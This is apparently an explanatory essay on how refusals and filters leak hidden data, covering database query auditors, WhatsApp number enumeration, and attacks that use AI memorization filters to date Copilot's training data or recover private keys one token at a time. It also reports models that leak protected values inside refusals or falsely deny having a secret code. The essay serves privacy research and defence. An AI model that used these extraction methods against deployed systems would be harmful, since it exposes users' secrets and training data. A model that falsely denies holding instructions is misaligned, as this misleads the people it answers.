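Messaging apps have a similar problem. When someone installs WhatsApp and shares their address book, the app uploads the phone numbers and WhatsApp's servers reply with the ones that have accounts. Without this step, called contact discovery, new users wouldn't know whom they could message. But it also lets anyone check whether a phone number has an account.

Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, tested 63 billion phone numbers and found 3.5 billion accounts. The researchers, most of them at the University of Vienna, adapted an open-source program that communicates directly with WhatsApp's servers, and sent up to 50,000 numbers in one query. They ran five sessions at a time from a single university server and made no attempt to disguise themselves. Each session checked about 7,000 numbers a second, or roughly 125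 million an hour for all five. At that rate, they could have tested in about 25 minutes the 50.5 million US numbers that took an earlier team 34 days through the official app.

The researchers put most of their ingenuity into choosing which numbers to try. International phone numbers can have up to 15 digits, so there are far too many to try them all. The researchers used the formats in a Google software library to generate possible mobile numbers for 245 countries, which gave 646 billion. Austria and Indonesia accounted for 93% of these. Austria had 511 billion possible numbers for about nine million people, but the ones in use cluster in certain blocks. The researchers found those blocks and cut the Austrian list to 480 million. For Indonesia, they kept only the prefixes they found on Wikipedia and in web forums.

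About one in 18 numbers on the final list had an account. Testing the whole list at full speed would take about three weeks. WhatsApp never blocked the server's IP address, and its only action against the researchers' accounts was one temporary ban, which they attributed to their own error.

The servers revealed more than whether an account existed. For each account, the researchers could retrieve the public encryption keys and the number of linked devices, and they could often tell from details of the keys whether the phone was an iPhone or an Android. About 57% of accounts had a public profile picture, and 29% had a readable "about" text, which sometimes disclosed the owner's religion, politics or work email address. The researchers downloaded 77 million pictures from numbers with the +1 country code. Software detected a face in about two-thirds of a random sample, so a criminal could have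 built a directory that finds a phone number from a photograph. Message contents remained encrypted, and the researchers deleted their data before publishing.

In some places, just knowing whether a phone number had a WhatsApp account was sensitive. The team found 2.3 million accounts with Chinese numbers and 1.6 million in Myanmar, where the authorities banned WhatsApp. Lists of phone numbers also stay useful for years. Nearly half of the numbers in a Facebook leak that became public in 2021 still had active WhatsApp accounts.

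Meta, which owns WhatsApp, was slow to react. The researchers first reported weak rate limits in September 2024. In April 2025 they told Meta they had tested numbers on a large scale, and Meta closed the report as "not applicable". They reopened it two days later, but serious discussions began only at the end of August, days before they planned to publish.

By early October 2025, the researchers had confirmed that Meta's new defenses worked. WhatsApp now estimates how many distinct accounts each user has looked up and limits the total over the lifetime of the user's account. This count distinguishes harvesters from ordinary users better than the number of queries would, because an ordinary user looks up the same few hundred contacts repeatedly, while a harvester always needs new ones. WhatsApp also uses the estimates in software to detect likely harvesters, and limits how many public pictures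 and "about" texts a user can retrieve.

An attacker can still spread the work over many accounts, as the botnets did with IP addresses, but each account needs a phone number. If the lifetime limit were 10,000 queries, say, collecting all 3.5 billion accounts would take 350,000 accounts instead of five. The limit doesn't protect a person whose number the attacker already has, because a single query reveals whether that person uses WhatsApp, and contact discovery has to allow it.

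## When does refusing to answer give away the answer?

A database that publishes totals but keeps individual entries secret has a harder version of the clerk's problem. Someone can often work out one entry from totals that look harmless, so refusing questions about single people isn't enough. Deng (2010), in *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases*, gives the example of a table of sales commissions. The database refuses any total that covers only one record, so it won't directly give Alice's first-quarter commission on domestic sales. But it will give the total commission on domestic sales for everyone that quarter (2,500) and for everyone except Alice (1,700). The difference, 800, is her commission.

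To prevent this, a database can use an auditor, a program that checks each new question against the earlier answers and denies it if a truthful answer would expose an entry. In *Simulatable auditing* (2005), Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed that the denials can expose entries too. They extended the work in *Denials leak information* (2013).

### How a denial can expose the data

Suppose a database holds three numbers and must keep each one secret. Someone asks for their sum, and the database answers 15. They then ask for the largest number, and the database's auditor refuses to answer.

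The numbers average 5, so the largest is at least 5. If it were more than 5, say 9, the database could safely have returned it, because nobody could tell which of the three numbers it was. Only a maximum of 5 would be unsafe to return, because all three numbers would then have to be 5. The denial therefore reveals that they are all 5, which is what the auditor was meant to hide.

*Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives another example, credited to Nissim. Every value lies between 0 and 100, and a breach occurs if someone can narrow a value to a range one unit wide. An attacker asks for the sum of the first two values, and the auditor refuses. A sum of 80 would have been safe to release, because the first value could then be anything from 0 to 80. Only a sum of at most 1 or at least 199 would narrow the values to a one-unit range, so the refusal reveals that either both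 values are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100.

The attacker then asks for the sum of the second and third values, and the database answers 50. That rules out a second value of 99 or more. Together, the earlier denial and this answer show that the first two values are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50.

Part of the problem was that the auditor did not take its own denial into account. It checked the second question only against earlier answers. There were none, and a sum of 50 alone allows each value to be anywhere from 0 to 50. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes working out what each denial reveals and using that to assess later questions. This would not have protected the three fives, because a single denial revealed them. Once the attacker had asked for the maximum, an answer would have revealed them too.

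Denials can leak data even if users may ask only one type of question. In another of Deng's examples, a database reveals that the largest of four values is 10 and then refuses to give the largest of the first three. The refusal shows that the fourth value is 10, because only then would an answer have exposed anything. If the database does answer, the attacker can ask for the largest of two of those three values and see whether it refuses.

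### Refusals that anyone could predict

All these auditors looked at the secret values before deciding whether to refuse. Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed that an auditor should be *simulatable*, meaning that someone who can't see the data could reproduce its decisions from the new question and the earlier questions and answers. Such an auditor checks every set of data that fits the earlier answers. If a truthful answer would cause a breach for any of them, it refuses to answer, whatever the real data are.

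After revealing that three numbers sum to 15, a simulatable auditor always refuses to give their maximum, because a maximum of 5 would reveal that all three are 5. It refuses even if the numbers are 2, 4 and 9. The attacker could have predicted the refusal before asking, so they learn nothing new from it.

The proof only makes this more precise. Imagine a list of all the sets of data that fit the earlier answers. An auditor that looks at the real data denies the question for some entries on the list and answers it for others, so a denial lets the attacker cross off the others. A simulatable auditor makes the same decision for every entry, so the attacker can't cross off any. In symbols,

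P(denial | data, history, question) = P(denial | history, question)

where the history is the earlier questions and their answers. A denial is equally likely under every possible set of data, so it multiplies the odds of each possibility by the same number, and their relative odds stay the same.

This proof covers only what the denials reveal. The answers must also be safe, and to ensure that, the auditor needs to know what the attacker already knows. If the attacker has learned the first value from a colleague, the sum of the first two values reveals the second. Two people with separate accounts could also ask one question each and combine the answers, unless the auditor treats them as one person.

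The same fix works for rules that use probabilities. The slides for *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* describe a system that rejects a question if the answer would make an attacker more than 15% confident of the secret. Suppose the secret is a person's age, and the attacker thinks every age from 21 to 30 is equally likely. The attacker asks whether the person is under 24. If the answer is no, seven ages remain at about 14% each, so the system would answer. If the answer is yes, three ages remain at about 33% each, so the system would reject the question, and the attacker would know that the answer was yes. The slides solve this by checking the limit for every possible secret, so the system rejects this question even for a person of 27.

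### What predictable refusals cost

The price is that the auditor refuses many questions it could have answered safely. How many depends on the type of question.

For sums of numbers that have no upper or lower limit, making denials predictable requires no extra denials. Subtracting one total from the other exposes Alice's commission whatever she earned. Deng describes a standard check that treats each total as an equation and tests whether some combination of the equations isolates a single entry. The check uses only the list of entries each total covers, not the amounts, so its denials are already predictable.

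A simulatable auditor withholds more safe answers when the questions ask for a maximum. If each of the four values whose maximum is 10 is equally likely to be the largest, then three times out of four the largest of the first three is also 10, and the database could safely give that answer. The auditor has to refuse every time, because the fourth value might be the 10 and answering would then reveal it.

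Simulatable auditing loses the most useful answers when the data is yes-or-no. Suppose a researcher asks how many of 100 patients have HIV. An answer of 37 would not identify anyone, but an answer of 100 would reveal that every patient has it. If nobody may ever learn one patient's status for certain, a simulatable auditor must refuse this and every similar count, because it decides without looking at the true answer. Shmatikov treats this problem as a reason for an auditor to consider the actual values, but its refusals can then reveal information about them. An auditor could instead tolerate a very small risk of a breach or, as Shmatikov mentions, add random noise to the answers.

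An auditor can also refuse less often by letting denials reveal a little, as long as it checks that what they reveal is harmless. Privacy requires only that the attacker doesn't learn a secret, so denials don't have to be completely uninformative.

### Why random refusals are not enough

A less demanding option is to keep the auditor that looks at the data and hide its denials among random ones. Suppose it denies every dangerous question and 10% of harmless ones. A denial is then ten times as likely if the question is dangerous, so it multiplies the odds of danger by ten. An attacker who put the chance of danger at 2% (odds of 1:49) would raise it to about 17% (10:49) after a denial.

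The attacker can also ask again. If the auditor makes a new random choice each time, a second denial raises the chance to 67% and a third raises it to 95%. If the auditor ever answers, the attacker knows the question was harmless.

The auditor could store its decisions and give the same reply whenever someone repeats a question. It would then have to recognize the same question in other forms, because someone who is refused the sum of three numbers can ask for their average and multiply by three. A system that accepts ordinary language would have to recognize far more variations.

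Even with perfect recognition, the odds still increase tenfold the first time. If the auditor denied half of all harmless questions, the odds would only double. To eliminate the increase, the auditor would have to deny every harmless question that an attacker couldn't distinguish from a dangerous one, as a simulatable auditor does.

### Refusing or lying

A database can also protect a secret by giving a false answer instead of refusing. Researchers have compared the two methods in *controlled query evaluation*, in which a program called a censor checks each answer before the user sees it. Biskup and Weibert trace the approach in *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation* to a 1983 study of refusal by Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet, and to later work on lying by Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian.

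The administrator starts by listing potential secrets, which are statements that the user must not learn if they are true. One might be that a job applicant has cancer. If the applicant doesn't have cancer, the user is allowed to learn that. The censor keeps a log of what the user knows, and it refuses or lies if the true answer would let the user deduce a secret.

Biskup and Weibert consider a secret protected if, however many questions the user asks, another possible database in which the secret is not true would have given the same replies. The user then can't rule out that the applicant is healthy.

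A censor fails this test if, like the clerk, it refuses only when the answer is yes. If the database always has a yes or a no, the censor must refuse in both cases. According to *Glomarization FAQ*, a suspect with one crime to hide must likewise refuse to discuss every crime, including those they didn't commit. The police may still suspect them of hiding something, unless people with nothing to hide would refuse too.

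Incomplete databases are harder to protect because the correct reply is sometimes "I don't know". If a database always gives that reply when it lacks the answer, a refusal shows that it contains the answer, and that fact alone may need to be kept secret. In one of Biskup and Weibert's examples, Jim is supposed to be doing housework but sneaks out to watch his team play soccer. If his wife asks about the result, replying "I won't tell you" would reveal that he knows it, and therefore that he went.

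In *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert designed a censor for this situation. If "yes" would reveal a secret but "no" wouldn't, the censor refuses both when the answer is yes and when the database can't determine the answer. If the answer is no, it returns "no". They proved that the censor is safe by their definition and that it wouldn't be safe with fewer of these extra refusals.

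However, their definition only requires an innocent explanation to be possible, even if it is unlikely. Suppose a database shows that 20 of 1,000 applicants have cancer and 970 don't, and has no information on the other ten. The censor refuses to answer for the 20 with cancer and the ten with no information, so a refusal raises an employer's estimate of the chance that an applicant has cancer from about 2% to about 67%. A simulatable refusal would leave that estimate unchanged.

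Lying has the advantage that the user may not notice it, whereas a refusal is obvious. But if a censor only refuses, every answer the user gets is true. Biskup and Weibert point out that doctors and nurses need reliable information to choose the right medication.

Lies also have to fit with what the user already knows. Suppose an employer knows that an applicant has either cancer or AIDS, and both are potential secrets. If the database falsely answers that the applicant doesn't have cancer, the employer will conclude that the applicant has AIDS. A database that relies on lies must therefore prevent users from learning that at least one of several secrets is true.

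Biskup and Weibert's second method combines refusal with lying, often by answering "I don't know". When "yes" is the only answer that would reveal a secret, the censor replaces it with "I don't know", which it also says when the database has no information. It refuses only if "yes", "no" and "I don't know" would all reveal a secret, and then it refuses whatever the truth is. The refusals are therefore predictable, but an "I don't know" can still raise the odds that the answer is yes.

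The choice of method also depends on whether users know what is secret, which *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Bonatti) treats as a separate part of the problem. *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (Biskup, 2000) argues that if users don't know, refusal can protect the same secrets as lying while giving more useful answers. These users can't tell from a refusal whether "yes" or "no" would have revealed the secret. If users do know what is secret, the censor has to be stricter.

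### Applying the test to AI

These results are about databases, so applying them to AI systems is an inference. A refusal can reveal something about hidden data if the same request could have received a different reply had the data been different.

If a system refuses by applying a public rule to the question's text, the refusal reveals nothing about stored documents or customer records, because the reply would have been the same whatever they contained. A filter that labels a pathogen question "bio" is one example. The rule can also take the earlier conversation into account, because the outsider has seen that too.

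A refusal can reveal something about hidden data if the system checks that data before deciding whether to answer. For example, a filter might block an answer because it matches the training data, or an assistant might search private files and refuse only if it finds a confidential one. The refusal reveals less if the system often refuses for other reasons too.

Refusals that a model writes itself are harder to classify. Training data shapes both the information a model can produce and when it refuses, so a refusal could depend on hidden data even if the system looks nothing up during the conversation.

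A refusal can reveal hidden data through its wording as well as through the decision to refuse. Database theory treats a denial as one fixed signal, but a language model can word each refusal differently and may even include the secret. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 adversarial trials in which models had already been given a protected value. The models leaked the value in 52 trials, and in 27 of those they quoted it while refusing the request. Three of the nine configurations never leaked. A model's refusal is simulatable only if an outsider can predict everything in it that depends on the hidden data, including any explanation or quotation.

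Models also differ in whether they refuse or lie. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave eight models secret numbers and asked for them directly, with questions such as "What is your secret code?" None of the models revealed a number in 160 attempts. Some falsely said that they had no secret code, while others acknowledged that they had confidential instructions. Either reply can hide the number if the model would give it whatever the number was, but the second reveals that the model is hiding something. The researchers still measured leakage of the secrets by other means, so a model that replies safely to the direct question can leak its secret in other output.

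The test gives no protection if the rule or list is the secret. An outsider can predict a refusal only if they know the rule, so a company would have to publish the rule to make its system's refusals simulatable. Suppose an assistant refuses to discuss anyone on a secret list of names. Whether it refuses or answers a question about someone suggests whether that person is on the list. Even if the assistant never looks at any other private data, an outsider can work out the list by asking about many names, just as a harvester finds a mail server's addresses by trying many guesses.

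Revealing the censor's rule can also endanger other data. A censor can refuse less often if it relies on users not knowing what is secret. But as an outsider works out the rule from its refusals, they get better at interpreting later ones, and the censor may no longer be strict enough.

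## Can filters that block copied text reveal a model's training data?

A filter that checks a model's answers against its training data can reveal what is in that data, because it treats text found there differently from other text. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) used this difference to estimate when GitHub had collected the training data for Copilot, its coding assistant, and, in a simulation, to recover private keys. The matching services that GitHub and Microsoft now describe check indexes separate from the training data, so a match is weak evidence that a model was trained on the matched text. Google doesn't disclose what its equivalent service checks against.

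Language models memorize some passages and can repeat them word for word, which may infringe copyright or expose personal details. A *memorization filter* stops a model from outputting text that matches its training data. In one common design, the filter checks each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model picks it. If the token would complete a sequence of, say, 20 tokens that occurs in the training data, the model has to use its most likely alternative instead.

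Searching the whole training set for every token would take too long, so the filter uses a Bloom filter, a compact summary of a set of items. A Bloom filter never misses an item in the set but occasionally reports one that isn't. The design also lets through near copies, since changing a few words breaks up the matching sequences.

This kind of filter gives the user different words without an error message, so an outsider has to notice which text is missing.

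### Turning a test of absence into a test of presence

If the filter blocks every match, an outsider can be certain that any 20-token sequence the model outputs was not in the training data. Proving that a text was in the data is harder. When the model doesn't output a text, the filter may have blocked it, or the model may never have written it even without the filter.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that models don't memorize everything they learn from, so failing to extract a text from a model without a filter is no evidence that the text was absent from training. If a filter blocks copied text, the same failure counts as evidence that the text was present, but only if the model would otherwise have written it.

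Debenedetti and colleagues found two ways to separate these cases. The simpler one needs a filter that users can turn off, like Copilot's. The outsider turns it off and gives the model the start of a text. If the model doesn't continue the text correctly, the test is inconclusive. If it does, the outsider turns the filter on and tries again. The same continuation means that the text is not in the training data, and a different one means that it is. (This assumes that the model would otherwise give the same output both times.)

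If the filter is permanent, the outsider can instead make the model very likely to write the text. Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so the researchers used a prompt that made the target text by far the most likely continuation. If the model still didn't produce it, the filter was almost certainly the reason.

The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the model is to write the text when nothing blocks it. Call that probability *p*. The model never writes a text that the filter blocks, and it fails to write an unblocked text with probability 1 − *p*. After *m* independent failures, the odds that the text is in the training data are

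posterior odds = prior odds × 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)^*m*

If *p* is 5%, one failure multiplies the odds by 1.05, and 50 failures multiply them by only 13. If the context raises *p* to 99.9%, a single failure multiplies them by 1,000.

A block still doesn't identify the document that the model learned from. If the training data included a newspaper article that quoted a paragraph from a novel, the filter would block that paragraph even if the novel itself was never in the data. Some filters also block approximate matches, so their blocks show only that the data contained something similar. This would matter to a novelist who wanted to prove that a company had copied the whole book, but it doesn't matter for some other purposes. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, for example, counts near-duplicates of training texts as members of the training set, since the model was trained on their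 content.

### Dating Copilot's training data

Since June 2022, GitHub has let developers block Copilot suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). GitHub had not published how the filter worked, but Debenedetti and colleagues inferred from its behavior that it probably used approximate matching.

Researchers tested Copilot on code from tqdm, a popular software library. Programmers record changes to a project as dated "commits", so the researchers could tell when each piece of code first appeared. They took a random sample of commits whose code was still in the latest version and checked whether Copilot could write that code with its copied-text filter on.

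Copilot could write the code from every sampled commit made after October 2021, so none of that code was in the collection the filter checked. The test made several mistakes on older commits, but the share of code it classed as absent from the collection rose noticeably in October 2021. The researchers concluded that GitHub had probably last collected Copilot's training data that month.

This result needed only the test of absence, so the researchers could have obtained it even if users couldn't turn the filter off. They chose tqdm because its frequent commits let them narrow down the date. With a project that changed twice a year, they could have narrowed the date only to a window of about six months.

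The October 2021 date the researchers found may be the date of the filter's index and not of Copilot's training data. They believed that Copilot's filter was the only widely deployed one that checked the whole training set. But GitHub (2023) described the filter as comparing suggestions with "an index of all the public code on GitHub.com", which it could have built separately from the training set.

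Two things suggest that the researchers' interpretation was right, or nearly so. They gave the same date, October 2021, for the training data of other models by OpenAI, which developed Copilot's model. And an index that GitHub kept up to date would probably have included code from 2022. Most likely, the index and the training set came from the same snapshot of GitHub, but the experiment can't confirm this because it tests only the index the filter consults.

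### Recovering keys that the model had never learned

Guessing complete texts works for public code because the outsider already has the code, but it fails for a secret such as a private key, a long random string that a computer uses to prove its identity. The keys in the researchers' next experiment were 512 characters long, in an encoding with 64 different characters. There are more than 10^900 such strings, too many for anyone to list as candidates.

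A memorization filter lets an attacker recover a private key one token at a time because it responds even to fragments of the key. If the key starts with a standard header line, the attacker can begin there, test each possible next token to see whether the filter blocks it, add the blocked one to the known text, and repeat. This is like guessing a password on a website that confirms each character separately.

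Debenedetti and colleagues tried this in a simulation with GPT-Neo, a family of freely available language models. They built their own filter, which held every 20-token sequence in GPT-Neo's training data, and added 1,000 private keys to it. The models had never learned these keys, so they could not have leaked them from memory.

The test was more than 99.9% accurate at determining whether the filter held a given token sequence. However, each position in a key had over 10,000 possible tokens, so even a 0.1% error rate could leave about ten wrong candidates beside the right one. The researchers therefore followed one candidate at a time. A wrong candidate soon led to a dead end, where the filter blocked none of the possible next tokens, and the search then went back and tried another.

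They also tested common tokens first, much as spammers tried common surnames first. Even in random data, some tokens appear far more often than others, because a short token matches by chance more easily than a long one. This order must have saved many queries. Each key had hundreds of characters, and 340,000 queries are only enough to try 10,000 tokens 34 times, so the search usually found the right token early.

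| Model | Keys recovered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 90.3% | 376,000 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 90.0% | 338,000 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 89.8% | 344,000 |

Models with more parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, generally memorize more. But here the largest model leaked no more than the smallest, as one would expect if the leak came from the filter.

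At one query a second, 340,000 queries would take almost four days, or less if the attacker spread them over several accounts.

The experiment shows that a filter can leak a secret the model hasn't memorized, but not that anyone could have taken keys from Copilot or another product. The researchers' filter looked for exact matches of 20 tokens, so changing the last token changed its response. A filter that accepts approximate matches over 150 characters would probably be much harder to exploit this way, since it might block a passage even if the last few characters were wrong.

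Models' own refusals can also depend on whether a prompt contains part of a secret. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) found that two of three models refused more often to repeat a list if it included part of a secret code from their instructions.

### Why differentially private training doesn't protect the filter

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any single example hardly changes the probability of ending up with any particular model. Formally, take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one example. For every set S of possible models,

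P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how far each example can change the model at each training step and adds random noise.

If δ is zero, nothing an outsider learns from the model can multiply their odds that a given example was in the training data by more than e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. With that ε, an outsider who thought there was a 2% chance that somebody's record was in the data could raise their estimate to about 5% at most, no matter how many questions they asked the model.

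The guarantee covers the model but not a filter that consults the original data. Suppose a text occurs once in the training set. With the text in the data, the filter ensures that the system never outputs it. Without it, the system outputs it almost every time, given the right context. Putting these two probabilities into the formula gives

1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ

so δ would have to be about 1, which is no protection at all. Adding more noise to the training wouldn't help, because the filter reads the data directly.

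Making the filter itself differentially private would defeat its purpose. For a text that occurs only once, the filter would have to behave almost the same whether or not the text was in the data, so it couldn't reliably block copies of that text. A filter that blocked only widely copied passages might do better, because adding or removing one copy would rarely change its decision.

Debenedetti and colleagues measured a similar failure in deduplication, the removal of repeated items before training. Deduplication normally reduces memorization, but an attacker who can add to the training data can exploit it by planting many images that each resemble a target image without closely resembling one another. If the target is in the data, it links the planted images into one group of duplicates and the software deletes nearly all of them; otherwise, they stay. The attacker can then work out whether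 the target was there by checking whether the model learned from the planted images.

The researchers planted 256 images around one target and then trained with DP-SGD. The noise was meant to hide the effect of one image, but the target's presence affected 256. When the standard analysis gave an ε of 1, the system's real ε was at least 7.5, which raises the maximum change in the odds from a factor of 2.7 to about 1,800. When the analysis gave an ε of 3, the real ε was at least 22.

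They still recommend deduplication, because leaks from repeated data are much worse without it. A privacy guarantee for the whole system would have to cover every step that uses the original data.

### Revealing what other users submitted

A filter can also leak users' queries if it compares them with one another. Some filters do this to protect image classifiers, which identify what a picture shows. An attacker can try to fool a classifier by submitting many slightly altered copies of a picture until one gets the wrong label. To prevent this, the filter records a fingerprint of every image it receives and rejects any new image that closely resembles an earlier one.

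An attacker could split the copies among several accounts, as botnets split guesses among hijacked computers. One such defense, called Blacklight, therefore pools the fingerprints of all users' images. The pooled record is a hidden set that anyone can test by submitting an image and seeing whether the system rejects it.

To test this, Debenedetti and colleagues took 2,000 small photographs from a public collection and submitted 1,000 of them to represent ordinary users' queries. Then, acting as the attacker, they submitted all 2,000. The system rejected every image it had already received and none of the others.

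With only 1,000 unsubmitted images tested, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would matter mainly to an attacker who tried millions of pictures.

The attacker needs a copy of the image, or something very close to it, so they can't use this method to reconstruct an unknown picture. They also get only one clean test of each image, because the system records the first submission and would reject a second one anyway.

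The researchers suggest that the system could wait for a random number of similar images before rejecting one. For example, it could pick a number from one to ten for each picture and reject a new copy once it has already received that many. An attacker keeps submitting the same picture until the system rejects it. If one other user had submitted it before, the rejection comes between the first and tenth attempts. If nobody had, it comes between the second and eleventh. The attacker learns for certain whether someone else had submitted the picture only if the rejection comes on the first or eleventh attempt, which has a 10% chance of happening in either case. However, someone trying to fool the classifier may get ten altered copies through before the system rejects one.

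The same problem could affect tools that detect AI-generated text by storing everything a model writes and searching for matches. Anyone with a copy of a text could check whether the model had written it for another user. In 2023, defenses against copying a model through repeated queries did not pool data across users, but the researchers warned that pooling it would cause the same leak.

### What matching notices disclose now

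These results are from 2023, and newer filters often check a chosen collection of works instead of everything a model learned from. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes BloomScrub, which stores every 25-character sequence from a collection of copyrighted texts in a Bloom filter. BloomScrub looks for these sequences in the model's answer and joins overlapping ones into longer quotes. Since a Bloom filter never misses an item in its set, BloomScrub always finds exact quotes of at least 25 characters from the collection.

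A longer passage that the filter doesn't detect is therefore also certain not to be in the collection. This test of absence works as before, but it now applies to the list of protected works. A model could have learned from books that aren't on the list, and the list could include books the model never learned from.

Such lists may well become more common. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) describes the defense a company would otherwise use as refusing to complete passages from listed works. Its experiments were meant to show that longer lists cause more mistaken blocks in ordinary text, but they showed no such increase.

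GitHub Copilot compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, against an index of public repositories on GitHub. The index excludes private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it every few months. Repeating the 2023 experiment today would therefore probably reveal when GitHub last refreshed the index, not when a model's training data ended.

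Users can set Copilot to discard suggestions that match existing code or to show them with a reference. If they accept a matching suggestion, a log lists the web address of each file where the code appears, along with any license. GitHub says under 1% of suggestions match. These notices reveal much more than a block does, but the files they point to are mostly public already. Someone who searched GitHub could predict most matches, so the notices are close to simulatable refusals.

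The exception is code that its owner has removed. GitHub warns that a search may return code that has been deleted or moved since the index was created. If a programmer published a password by mistake and deleted it a day later, the index could keep it until the next refresh. Somebody who guessed the surrounding code might then confirm that the password had once been public. However, the log only covers suggestions that Copilot makes, so that person would still have to get Copilot to write the code.

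Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, offers separate checks for text and code that developers can apply to language models' output. The text check covers song lyrics, news, recipes and selected web content, currently only pages from the medical site WebMD. The thresholds vary by type, and Microsoft allows up to 11 words of a song and up to 200 characters of a news article.

The text check returns only true or false, as Microsoft's *Quickstart* shows. The code check also lists the public repositories that contain the code and their licenses, according to Microsoft (2024). Its index stops at April 6, 2023, so it can't detect code that appeared on GitHub later.

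An outsider mapping Microsoft's database has an easier task than the researchers did with Copilot, because the check is a separate service. A developer can send it a candidate text directly, without having to persuade a model to write it. But a positive result shows only that Microsoft holds a matching text. The service gives the same result whichever model wrote the text, so it can't reveal what any particular model was trained on.

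Gemini, Google's family of models, gives the clearest signal but the least information about what it checks. When a response ends with the finish reason "RECITATION", an outsider doesn't have to work out whether the model would have written the text. Google's *GenerateContentResponse* defines this reason as a possible "recitation from a source". Separate citation fields can give the source's title, web address, license and publication date, and mark which part of the answer matches it.

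Google says two of its other products also cite long quotations. *How Gemini Code Assist works* says the coding assistant cites its source when it quotes at length, and *View related sources from Gemini Apps* says the chatbot links to a web page when it quotes a large amount of the page's text.

None of this shows whether the source was in the training data. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says only that the output "may resemble certain data", and advises developers to make their prompts more distinctive or increase the randomness of the model's word choices. A reply on Google's developer forum, apparently from late 2024, did refer to copyrighted sources in the model's training data. That is weak evidence, since a forum reply is not formal documentation and may only reflect its author's understanding of how the filter works.

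Users' reports also suggest caution in interpreting these stops. The forum reply, in *RECITATION just started out the blue*, was to Martin_Phee, who had been using Gemini to process documents from the US Food and Drug Administration's website. After about 24,000 files, he suddenly began to get many recitation stops citing a patent application he wasn't using. The patent application may have shared wording with his documents.

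In a 2026 post, *finishReason*, the developer of a legal assistant reported a growing number of stops on contracts, leases and court reports that users had uploaded. The assistant passed much of each document to Gemini word for word, so Gemini could have copied the matching text from the prompt. Many leases also share standard clauses, which could trigger a stop even if the lease itself had never been in any collection.

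## Do a model's own refusals show whether a text was in its training data?

When no filter is involved, a user can learn very little from a refusal about whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A mail server checks each address against its list of mailboxes, and a copied-text filter checks an index, but a language model has no list of its training texts to check. Training on a document slightly changes the model's parameters, and for most documents the only trace is a small shift in the probabilities the model gives to words. Researchers who can read those probabilities still struggle to tell whether one document was in the data, and a refusal gives a user much less information than they have.

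### Three reasons to refuse a song

Suppose a user asks for the lyrics of a famous song and the model replies that it can't reproduce them. The model may have learned the lyrics, and its developers may have trained it not to repeat them. Or it may react to the word "lyrics" and refuse for any song, including one that doesn't exist. Or it may refuse because it learned from reviews and charts that the song is famous and under copyright, without having seen any of the lyrics.

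To separate these explanations, a researcher would need songs that differ only in whether the lyrics were available for training. For example, songwriters could each write two songs of similar style, length and title, publish one chosen by coin toss, and keep the other private. Once a company had trained a new model, the researcher would ask it for the lyrics to each song, using the same wording. If the model refused 95% of the published songs and 90% of the unpublished ones, a refusal would multiply the odds that a song was in the training data by only 1.06. If it refused 10% of the unpublished ones instead, a refusal would multiply the odds by 9.5.

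No study appears to have run this test on refusals. The closest experiments use similar controls but measure the model's word probabilities.

### The membership inference experiment

Membership inference means working out whether a particular item was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried it on classifiers built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, so merely revealing that someone was in it would disclose sensitive information.

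Researchers often describe membership inference as a game, as *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) does. A challenger picks an item either from the training set or from the wider population of similar items. The attacker sees the item, queries the model and answers "in" or "out".

With a language model, the attacker usually starts from the loss, which measures how improbable the text is under the model, averaged over its tokens. Training on a text lowers its loss, so a low loss hints at membership. But predictable text, such as a standard legal notice, has a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on it. Stronger attacks therefore compare the loss with that of reference models, which are similar models trained without the text. If the reference models' loss is just as low, the low loss is no sign of membership.

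Researchers often measure an attack's success by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. But an attack with a fairly high AUC can still be useless for showing that a particular text was in the training data, because that requires a threshold that non-members almost never cross. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or less.

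### How well the strongest attacks work

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Each model's training set was a random half of a fixed pool of texts from C4, a public collection of web pages, so the texts in it didn't differ systematically in date or topic from those left out. To attack one model, the researchers used 128 others as references and tested whether its loss on a text was more like the losses of models trained on that text or of models trained without it.

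Models trained with a single pass over an amount of text suited to their size had AUCs from 0.547 to 0.699, and the largest scored only 0.553. Training a 140-million-parameter model for ten passes raised its AUC from 0.573 to 0.797, but developers of large models commonly train for only one pass.

Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were in it, compared with about 500 expected from a random selection. Yet the model could recite hardly any of the 713. Even for the easiest, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting the next 50 tokens. So even if a model refused exactly the texts it could recite, its refusals would not reveal most of its training data.

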